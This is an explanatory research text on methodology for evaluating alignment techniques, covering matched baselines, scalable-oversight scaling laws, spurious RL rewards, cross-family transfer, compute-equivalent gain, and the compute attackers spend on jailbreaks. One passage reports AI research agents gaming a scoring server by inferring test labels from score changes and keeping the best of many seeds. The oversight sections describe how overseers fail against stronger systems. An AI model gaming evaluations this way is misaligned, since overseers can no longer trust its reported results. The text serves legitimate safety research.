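The models in these experiments are also far behind current ones, many of which reason at length before answering. A single call may now include several attempts and checks, so two methods with the same number of calls can use very different amounts of compute. A fair comparison with such models would count every input and output token, including hidden reasoning.

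### Self-correction and the answer key

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and then tries again. Huang and colleagues tested this with and without feedback on whether the answer was right. With feedback, they checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as the two matched. Without it, the model's own review determined whether the answer changed.

| Model and test | First answer | After correction, with the answer key | After two rounds, without it |
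|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Using the answer key to decide which answers to revise makes self-correction look better, because a correct answer is never changed to a wrong one. Even random guessing would then raise accuracy. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would fix half of them. That would add about 12 points to GPT-3.5's score, compared with the 14 it gained from self-correction. Very little of the gain is therefore evidence that the model could find its own mistakes.

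Without the answer key, the models changed more correct answers to incorrect ones than the reverse. GPT-3.5's large loss on CommonSenseQA was probably due to plausible wrong options and a prompt that encouraged it to change its answer. Huang and colleagues tried other prompt wordings with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, but self-correction never improved on the accuracy of the first answers.

Outside feedback can still be legitimate. For example, a programmer can run tests on a model's code without knowing the correct program. The baseline should then use the same tests, perhaps to pick a passing program from as many attempts as the self-correcting model makes. Otherwise the comparison measures the value of the tests as well as the value of revising.

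The prompts also need to give the same information about the task. In one earlier study, self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a test of writing text under set constraints. Huang and colleagues noticed that the revision instructions described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When they put that information in the original prompt, the first answer scored 81.8%. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1% and used seven model calls instead of one.

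### When both sides become more capable

Even a well-matched experiment only covers particular judges and debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability of both sides. Oversight becomes a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and each has an Elo score, a rating best known from chess. On the usual scale, the difference in scores predicts the result:

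chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's score − overseer's score) / 400))

A model's score in a game stays flat while its general capability is too low for it to play, rises in a straight line as that capability improves, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game. Engels and colleagues checked this account on a version of Nim and then applied it to four oversight games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

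Suppose the overseer and the system both start with a score of 1,000, so the overseer wins half the time. Both then gain 200 points of general capability, and each point adds 1 to the system's score but 0.5 to the overseer's. The scores become 1,200 for the system and 1,100 for the overseer, and the overseer's chance of winning falls to 36%, although the oversight method and the difference in general capability have not changed.

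The flat parts of the curve can also mislead. Any method will look useless if the overseer is too weak to play the game, which may be why Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate even when the article was hidden. And if success in a game mostly tracks general capability, measuring what the oversight method adds requires a baseline without it.

Engels and colleagues also use the model to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the final system is 300 points stronger than the first overseer, every point of capability adds 1 to either side's score, and an overseer has a 500-point advantage over a system of equal capability. If every step has to succeed, the whole process works 76% of the time with one step, 78% with two and 75% with three. With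 an advantage of only 300 points, a single step is best at 50%, and using three lowers the chance to 44%. A developer who overestimates how much an oversight method contributes could therefore add steps that make oversight less reliable.

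## Repeating the test on other model families and at production scale

Many of the experiments described so far used models from a single family. A matched baseline shows what a technique adds to those models, but the gain may depend on something they learned in pretraining that other models did not. Testing more sizes from the same family doesn't rule this out, because the small and large versions learned from much the same text. The RLAIF experiments give reason for caution, since GPT-4's feedback improved Llama 7B much less than the other base models.

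### Random rewards on Qwen, Llama and OLMo

The clearest example is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), which studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in mathematics. In this method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

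The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model, first with correct rewards and then with rewards that carried less information about correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
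| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training with correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, but rewards assigned by coin toss produced 21.4, so knowing which answers were right added only 7.7. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would credit the correct rewards with all 29.1 points.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Models from the same family generally behaved alike. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved even when only wrong answers earned a reward, but the random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. They also tried two methods published by others, training on a single example and training on the model's own majority votes. Both worked consistently on Qwen models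 and, with few exceptions, did little for the rest.

Much of the Qwen2.5-Math gain seems to come from the model writing Python code more often in its answers. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python, without any training, raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

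Rewarding answers by coin toss can strengthen a habit even though it pushes every kind of answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how far training can move each token's probability at a time. Suppose the limit is 20%. Training stops pushing a token up from 1% when it reaches 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%. Downward pushes stop at 0.8% and 72%. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely, which helps if they belong to a useful habit. When the researchers turned clipping off, runs improved or got worse by chance.

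### The dispute over contaminated tests

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the problems on a newer test, LiveMathBench.

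Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorized problems, because general mathematical ability should have helped on the new problems too.

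That conclusion is a little too strong, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more ways than being new. For example, planning a solution in code may be less useful for arithmetic. But other results also fit the contamination account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. On the 2025 AIME, where it could complete none, the weaker rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These figures are rough because each competition has only 30 problems.

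The untrained model's score was also misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardized ones. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting worked examples in the prompt.

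*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not overlap with the data listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, describes a third explanation, that stronger models gain from random rewards whatever their family and that clipping has too little effect to matter. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

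The effect also does not seem to be unique to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Random rewards may therefore strengthen useful behaviour in several families when the prompt elicits it.

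### What this implies for alignment techniques

These experiments all concern training for capability, and they don't show that any alignment technique fails. But alignment training could produce the same illusion. A base model's training data may include published safety tests and many conversations in which other AI systems refuse dangerous requests. Almost any further training in a conversational format might then bring out refusals, whatever behaviour it rewards.

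Researchers can test for this by training a third copy of the model on the same data with the preference labels shuffled. Suppose the untreated model scores 60 on a safety test, the copy with shuffled labels 67 and the copy with real labels 70. The technique's effect over the matched baseline is 10 points, but only 3 depend on what people preferred. The other 7 are still useful to the developer of that model, but they are the most likely to disappear in a family with different pretraining data.

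### From small Qwen models to Claude Sonnet 4

A technique that works on small research models can also fail on the large ones that companies sell. Anthropic tested this in a study of automated alignment research, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of finding better weak-to-strong methods, measured by performance gap recovered (PGR). The weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion.

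Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chat answers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about 800 hours of combined work. The agents had far more attempts and could make unlimited submissions to the scoring server. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, but the best score from so many submissions is still likely to be too high.

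Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematics answers and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker for code. These tests used the same two Qwen models, so they do not show whether the methods work in another model family.

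The test on Claude Sonnet 4 changed the model, the dataset and the training system at once. Wen and colleagues used a method that corrects the weak supervisor's labels with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines the two:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

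A now has a 37% chance of being better, so the corrected label favours B. The full method also estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example, trains the student on the corrected labels, and uses the student's predictions to correct the labels again.

On Sonnet 4, the best version improved the score by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the method tested here the agents' most effective, but the full study gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, not 0.97. The method with the highest PGR may never have been tested at this scale.

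Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out everything Sonnet 4 knew. They asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example, if the strong model gives A a 50% chance, the formula returns 0.70, so the method adds nothing to the supervisor's label. Letting the model reason before choosing might have produced stronger preferences, but they did not try this. This version of the method did not carry over, but the result leaves open whether the idea can work on large models.

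Negative results may also fail to transfer. In the same study, methods that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but the researchers think some might work on more capable ones.

### Ten alignment failures in small models

Anthropic's next study, in August 2026, measured safety more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train away ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. They competed to find the method that closed the largest share of the gap to a perfect score.

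The study included several controls against borrowed capability and narrow gains. Agents could not train the small model on their own answers or on those of any larger model, so distillation can't explain the results. The overall score was a geometric mean, which fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents for testing the finished methods.

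Across the ten problems, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, and the top-scoring method for each problem also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Further tests showed why several benchmarks were necessary. When agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes) with only one benchmark to improve, their best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks.

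The researchers then retrained larger models with the selected methods. For all ten problems, the gain on the hidden benchmark persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The deception method, for example, was developed on Gemma-2-2B and still helped on a model 4.5 times as large (nominally about 9 billion parameters). The larger treated models also did at least as well as their untreated versions in Petri, a test in which another AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test.

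The evidence that the methods preserved general capability is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of three capability benchmarks fell entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, this check missed losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic wrote that the methods did not degrade capabilities, but the check could rule out only a large loss.

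The comparison with people also needs care. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to write down each idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the headroom across runs, and the human proposals closed an average of 20%. These averages exaggerate the difference between the best ideas on each side, which Anthropic put at 20%. The ban on stronger teachers applied to both the agents and the people, so training data from a more capable model does not explain the agents' lead.

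The study covered five model families but used only one starting model for each problem, such as Gemma for deception and Phi for jailbreaks. Success on ten problems therefore doesn't show that any one method works across families. The researchers also chose the models with the most room to improve, which may overstate the gains, because a low starting score can be partly due to chance.

In separate runs, agents worked on ten problems at once in GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with a check for whether the models had started refusing harmless requests. On the GLM model, the best method that passed the check scored 21.6 on a combined measure of headroom closed. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the check. Without the check, the reported gain would have been more than twice as large.

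Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap measured with Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This shows that the search can work at production scale, but not that a method found on small models transfers to a large one. The early version had already received some training on alignment-related data, and Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose its best dataset. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

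### Analysing results from several families

When researchers repeat a test in several families, the results vary for two reasons. The technique may really work better in some families, and chance affects every run. A simple model separates the two:

effect in one run = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average technique effect across families, u is the amount by which one family differs from that average, and e is the chance error in one run. If J families each have K runs with different random seeds, the standard error of the estimated average is:

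√[ τ²/J + σ²/(J × K) ]

τ is the standard deviation of u, and σ is the standard deviation of e. Suppose τ is 6 points and σ is 3. Twenty runs in one family give a standard error of about 6.0 points, while five runs in each of four families give about 3.1 for the same number of runs. More seeds reduce only the second term. Worse, a researcher with one family can't estimate τ at all and might report a standard error of 0.7, which describes the uncertainty for that family alone.

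Treating every run as independent causes the same mistake when there are several families. Suppose the average effects in four families are 9, 7, 1 and −1 points, with five seeds in each and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. Treating the 20 runs as independent gives an overall average of 4 and a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.2, which looks like clear evidence. If the researcher averages within each family first and calculates the interval from those four averages, it is −3.6 to 11.6. The technique clearly helps the first two families, but the data don't show that it would help a fifth.

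When judging whether a result extends to new model families, researchers should group different sizes of one model together, along with versions trained further from the same base model. Shao and colleagues tested ten models, but these form only three such groups. Models in the same family can still respond differently. The sentence about Python that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%, so researchers should report each model's result as well as the family average.

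With few families, it also helps to check whether the effects have the same sign. If a technique does nothing and each family is equally likely to show a small gain or loss, five families will all show a gain 1 time in 32. This check doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it requires independent results. The ten drops in instruction-following in the August study would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if they were independent, but the ten methods started from only five models. If one model's starting score was too high by chance, every method tested on that model would appear to lower it. Counting each model once gives a probability of 1 in 32.

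Few studies cover enough model families for such a test. With two families, a technique that does nothing will appear to help both one time in four. Shao and colleagues list ten papers on reinforcement learning that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Among the alignment studies described earlier, Lee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback within the PaLM 2 family, and Howe and colleagues' large robustness grid covered Pythia and Qwen2.5.

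## Expressing a technique's gain as an amount of training compute

Even when a technique works in several model families, the size of its effect can be hard to interpret. A gain of 6 points may be easy to achieve on one safety test and very hard on another, and the next, larger model might have made the same gain without the technique. Some researchers therefore convert the gain into training compute by estimating how much more compute it would have taken to reach the same score without the technique.

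### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
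3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide one by the other:

CEG = C′ / C

On a graph of score against training compute, treated and untreated models each form a curve. The technique effect is the vertical distance between the two curves, and the CEG is the horizontal distance.

Ideally, all the models belong to one family, and their developers have divided each compute budget well between model size and training data. Published results rarely include an untreated model at exactly the right size, so Davidson and colleagues often settled for a lower bound. If a small treated model outscores a larger untreated one, the CEG is at least the ratio of their training compute. When both models trained on the same amount of text, the compute ratio is roughly the ratio of their parameter counts.

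Effective compute is a related unit that also counts progress in algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the raw compute that would give the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. It estimates that raw compute in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and effective compute by a factor of more than 10. At those rates, a technique with a CEG of 32 is worth about 2.3 years of growth in raw compute, or at most 1.5 years of growth in effective compute. The second figure assumes that better algorithms raise the safety score as well as capability, which may not be true.

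### Large gains at low cost

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for techniques that developers use after pretraining. Most had a CEG above 5, and some had one above 20. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Compute per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; no gain in translation | 0.1% | Same |
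| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on several tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a verifier | Above 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Same |
| SFT and RLHF (InstructGPT) | Above 3,900 on following instructions; no gain on many language tests | 0.31% | Same |

The fourth technique is distillation, so its CEG includes capability that came from the teacher model. The student, a 13-billion-parameter model called Orca, roughly matched ChatGPT, which was trained with an estimated 10 times as much compute.

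These estimates are mostly about capability. Davidson and colleagues generally left out benchmarks of alignment, safety and fairness, although they did include TruthfulQA.

### InstructGPT and the verifiers

OpenAI had compared an alignment technique with model size before the term CEG existed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models of three sizes with SFT on human demonstrations and then with RLHF. Human raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 is about 135 times larger, so the CEG is above 130 for this measure. For the largest model, SFT and RLHF together used only 64.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), or 1.8% of the 3,640 that GPT-3's pretraining took. Davidson and colleagues' estimate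 was lower, at 0.31%.

Much of the gain came from prompting and SFT rather than RLHF. GPT-3 did better with worked examples in its prompt, better still after SFT, and best after RLHF. At the largest size, raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with the examples only 71% of the time. Davidson and colleagues estimated that going from prompting to SFT helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and that going from SFT to RLHF helped more than making it 130 times larger. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives their figure of 3,900.

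That figure is much less certain than 130. It comes from multiplying two gains, which assumes that neither reduces the other, and checking it directly would take an untreated model with about 5 trillion parameters, nearly 30 times the size of GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues also consider the measure too optimistic because RLHF trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. Raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model had learned more than the tastes of a few people, but it was still both trained and tested on preference.

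Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, made a similar comparison for a technique that chooses between answers. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on school mathematics problems, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size did.

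The verifier reduces the training compute needed but increases the compute used for each answer. If each answer takes 200 times as much compute, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier uses about seven times as much compute per question as the 175-billion-parameter model answering once. With the same inference compute, the larger model could answer seven times and take a majority vote. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also depended on the amount of training data, because verifiers didn't help when there were few training problems.

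### How the slope determines the result

Suppose the scores of untreated models rise by b points each time training compute grows tenfold. A technique that adds G points then has a compute-equivalent gain of:

CEG = 10^(G / b)

A 6-point gain can therefore be worth almost any amount of compute, depending on b:

| Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | CEG of a 6-point gain |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6 |
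| 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | Undefined |
| −2 | 0.001, which has no useful meaning |

The technique prevents the same number of failures in every row. Only how much extra compute improves the score changes, so a CEG of a million may mean that the technique is very good or that scaling improves this score very little.

Small errors in G also become large errors in the CEG. On a 300-question test, a difference like the one in the earlier example has a standard error of about 3.6 points. With b at 4 and a measured gain of 6 points, lowering the gain by one standard error gives a CEG of 4, and raising it by one gives a CEG of about 250. Errors in the slope widen the range further. Researchers should therefore report the gain in points and the slope beside any CEG.

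If the untreated score doesn't change with compute, no amount of compute is equivalent to the technique, even if the technique improves the score by only half a point. The same is true if the score gets worse with compute. For example, if larger untreated models are more sycophantic than smaller ones, extra compute can't match even a weak treatment for sycophancy.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of step-by-step reasoning for a 52-billion-parameter model on Aqua, a set of algebra questions. An untreated 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the untreated 52-billion-parameter one, and this falling trend led to a CEG of 0.05. A value that low would normally mean that the technique was harmful, but they called it meaningless. Step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy on the same questions by more than 10 points.

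A lower bound can hide this problem. Davidson and colleagues gave InstructGPT a CEG above 130 on TruthfulQA because the 1.3-billion-parameter version outscored the largest GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues reported that their main 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. If both comparisons used the same model version and scoring, GPT-3's score fell as the model grew, and the technique received a CEG above 130 even though it slightly lowered the small model's score.

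Compute is a suitable unit for a safety property when untreated models in the same family improve steadily with compute and at least one of them reaches the treated model's score. Recognizing which of two answers is more harmful may qualify, since larger models did this better in the Constitutional AI experiments. For such a property, the CEG is useful because it indicates how long a developer would have to wait for scaling to bring the same gain. When the trend is flat, falling or irregular, the difference in points or log-odds at each model size is the better measure.

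### Other families, other tests and larger models

A CEG measured on one model family may not apply to another. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the CEG of step-by-step reasoning from Google's PaLM models and found values above 9 on several tests. With a different family and mostly different tests, their estimates were between 1.2 and 2, excluding a meaningless result on Aqua. They suggest that the estimates differed because the new tests involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, and because the largest PaLM model had trained on too little text for its size. An undertrained large model makes scaling look less useful than it is, which inflates the CEG of any technique compared with scaling.

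The estimated gain can depend even more on the choice of test. Minerva is PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of this fine-tuning combined with majority voting by fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute. The estimates were 6 on GSM8K, 12 on a set of science and mathematics questions, 2,400 on university course problems and 1,200,000 on the MATH benchmark. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these values implausibly high and suspected that the straight line was wrong.

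Such estimates extend a trend far beyond any model yet trained. In what they called a naive extrapolation, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach 80% on GSM8K if accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of model size. Two years later, GPT-4's first answers scored 95.5% on GSM8K in Huang and colleagues' self-correction experiments. The estimates used by Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at only about 65 times that of GPT-3. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in much more than compute, so its score doesn't refute the trend for fine-tuned GPT-3 models. But a developer who had relied on that trend to value an alternative technique would have greatly overestimated how long the technique's advantage would last.

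### Gains that change with scale

Reporting a single CEG also suggests that the technique multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this holds for pretraining methods. They compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design, using models with up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level, which takes more compute. A group of smaller changes made to transformers since 2017, however, gave almost the same gain at every scale they tested.

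Gundlach and colleagues also measured the gain from several improvements combined. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. This is a reason to doubt multiplied estimates such as the 3,900 for InstructGPT, although pretraining methods may interact differently from SFT and RLHF.

Gundlach and colleagues' results challenge the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That paper found little sign that newer algorithms changed how steeply performance improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. They estimate a gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels, mostly by extrapolating the growing advantage of transformers from their very small models.

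*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their case against a constant multiplier but offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because they were increasing compute and looking for algorithms that could use it. Alignment researchers often search on small models, which could favour techniques whose value shrinks with scale. The weak-to-strong method's success on a small Qwen model and negligible gain on Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with this, though there are other possible explanations.

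An invented example shows how the CEG changes when a technique's effect on scores varies with scale. One unit of compute is the amount needed to train the smallest model. Untreated models score 60 at that size and gain 4 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Treated models score 66 at that size and gain 6 points with each tenfold increase.

| Compute | Untreated score | Treated score | Extra compute needed without the technique |
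|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 66 | 32 times |
| 100 | 68 | 78 | 316 times |

Another measure of the gain is how much compute the technique saves. An untreated model needs 100 units to score 68, and a treated one needs about 2.2, or 46 times less. Davidson and colleagues define the CEG as the extra compute an untreated model would need (316 here), while Gundlach and colleagues define it as the saving (46). The two definitions agree only if the CEG is constant across scales, so a paper has to specify which one it uses and at what scale.

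The measured gain also depends on the reference model. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, have an advantage over LSTMs that grows by about 63% a year as developers train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues treat their advantage over ordinary transformers as a constant factor of two. An alignment team that kept comparing its models with plain GPT-3 could likewise report a higher CEG every year without improving on its own previous technique.

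### Buying robustness with compute

Gains in robustness to attacks could naturally be expressed as an amount of compute, because developers can use compute for a larger model, adversarial training or longer reasoning. But increasing model size alone doesn't reliably improve robustness. In the grid by Howe and colleagues, it helped Pythia models on film reviews but not reliably on spam. Adversarial training therefore has a plausible training-compute equivalent on film reviews, but may have none on spam.

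Howe and colleagues also compared the compute defenders use for adversarial training with the compute attackers use. When both sides doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often at every model size tested. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think it might eventually reverse in sufficiently large models.

Developers can make reasoning models more robust by using more compute when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without any adversarial training for the tasks they tested. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models could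 benefit too, but that longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning.

The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that differences in model size do not explain this. Adversarial training can therefore increase the robustness gained from each unit of inference compute, so the gains from adversarial training and inference compute can't be converted to training compute separately and then added.

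*Risk Under Pressure*, from June 2026, prices safety training by the compute an attacker must spend to defeat it. Its main measure is the average compute per harmful request at which an attack has succeeded on half the requests. One set of tests covers four successive training stages of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, so model size is the same throughout. The costs below are in trillions of operations:

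| Training stage | Optimized nonsense suffix | Prompts rewritten by another model | Ready-made jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After SFT | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| After DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 504 | 72 | 26 |

"Not reached" means the attack succeeded on fewer than half the requests within ten attempts. SFT made every attack much more expensive, but later training reversed part of this increase. Comparing only the base and final models would show that the whole training sequence raised the cost of template attacks by a factor of 2.8, but not that SFT alone had raised it by a factor of 5.7.

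When models of different sizes are compared, the measure partly reflects the compute needed to run the target model. The suffix attack took 20 times as much compute against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But the attack runs the target model repeatedly, and each run takes roughly 14 times as much compute on the larger model, so most of the increase would have occurred even if the attack had succeeded after the same number of steps on both.

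The compute needed to break a model also depends on the attack. Safety-focused reinforcement learning raised the compute needed for rewritten prompts against Qwen3-4B from 31 to 45 trillion operations, but the suffix attack, which had not reached 50% success against the original model, did so against the safety-trained one. An attacker who can choose will use the method that needs the least compute. For both versions, that method was the templates, which needed only about 16% more compute after the safety training, up from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations.

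## Correlating safety benchmarks with a capability score

Matched baselines and compute equivalents need untreated models, which developers rarely provide. Scores for released models are much easier to collect. Ren and colleagues used such scores to find which safety tests more capable models do better on. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, then compared the two rankings. The result, called the capabilities correlation, measures how closely scores on a safety test follow capability in that set of models.

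### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The method has five steps:

1. Test a set of models on several capability benchmarks and put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so one with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
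3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of benchmark weights that spreads the models out as far as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1.
4. Multiply each model's standardized scores by the weights and add them up. The sum is the model's capability score.
5. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

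The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models. With m models and no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m × (m² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. The following invented example has five models and two capability benchmarks. When two benchmarks correlate positively, their weights are always equal, so the capability score is the sum of the two standardized scores divided by √2.

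| Model | Knowledge test | Mathematics test | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −1.8 | 52 |
| B | 40 | 15 | −1.1 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 0.2 | 58 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 71 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 2.2 | 69 |

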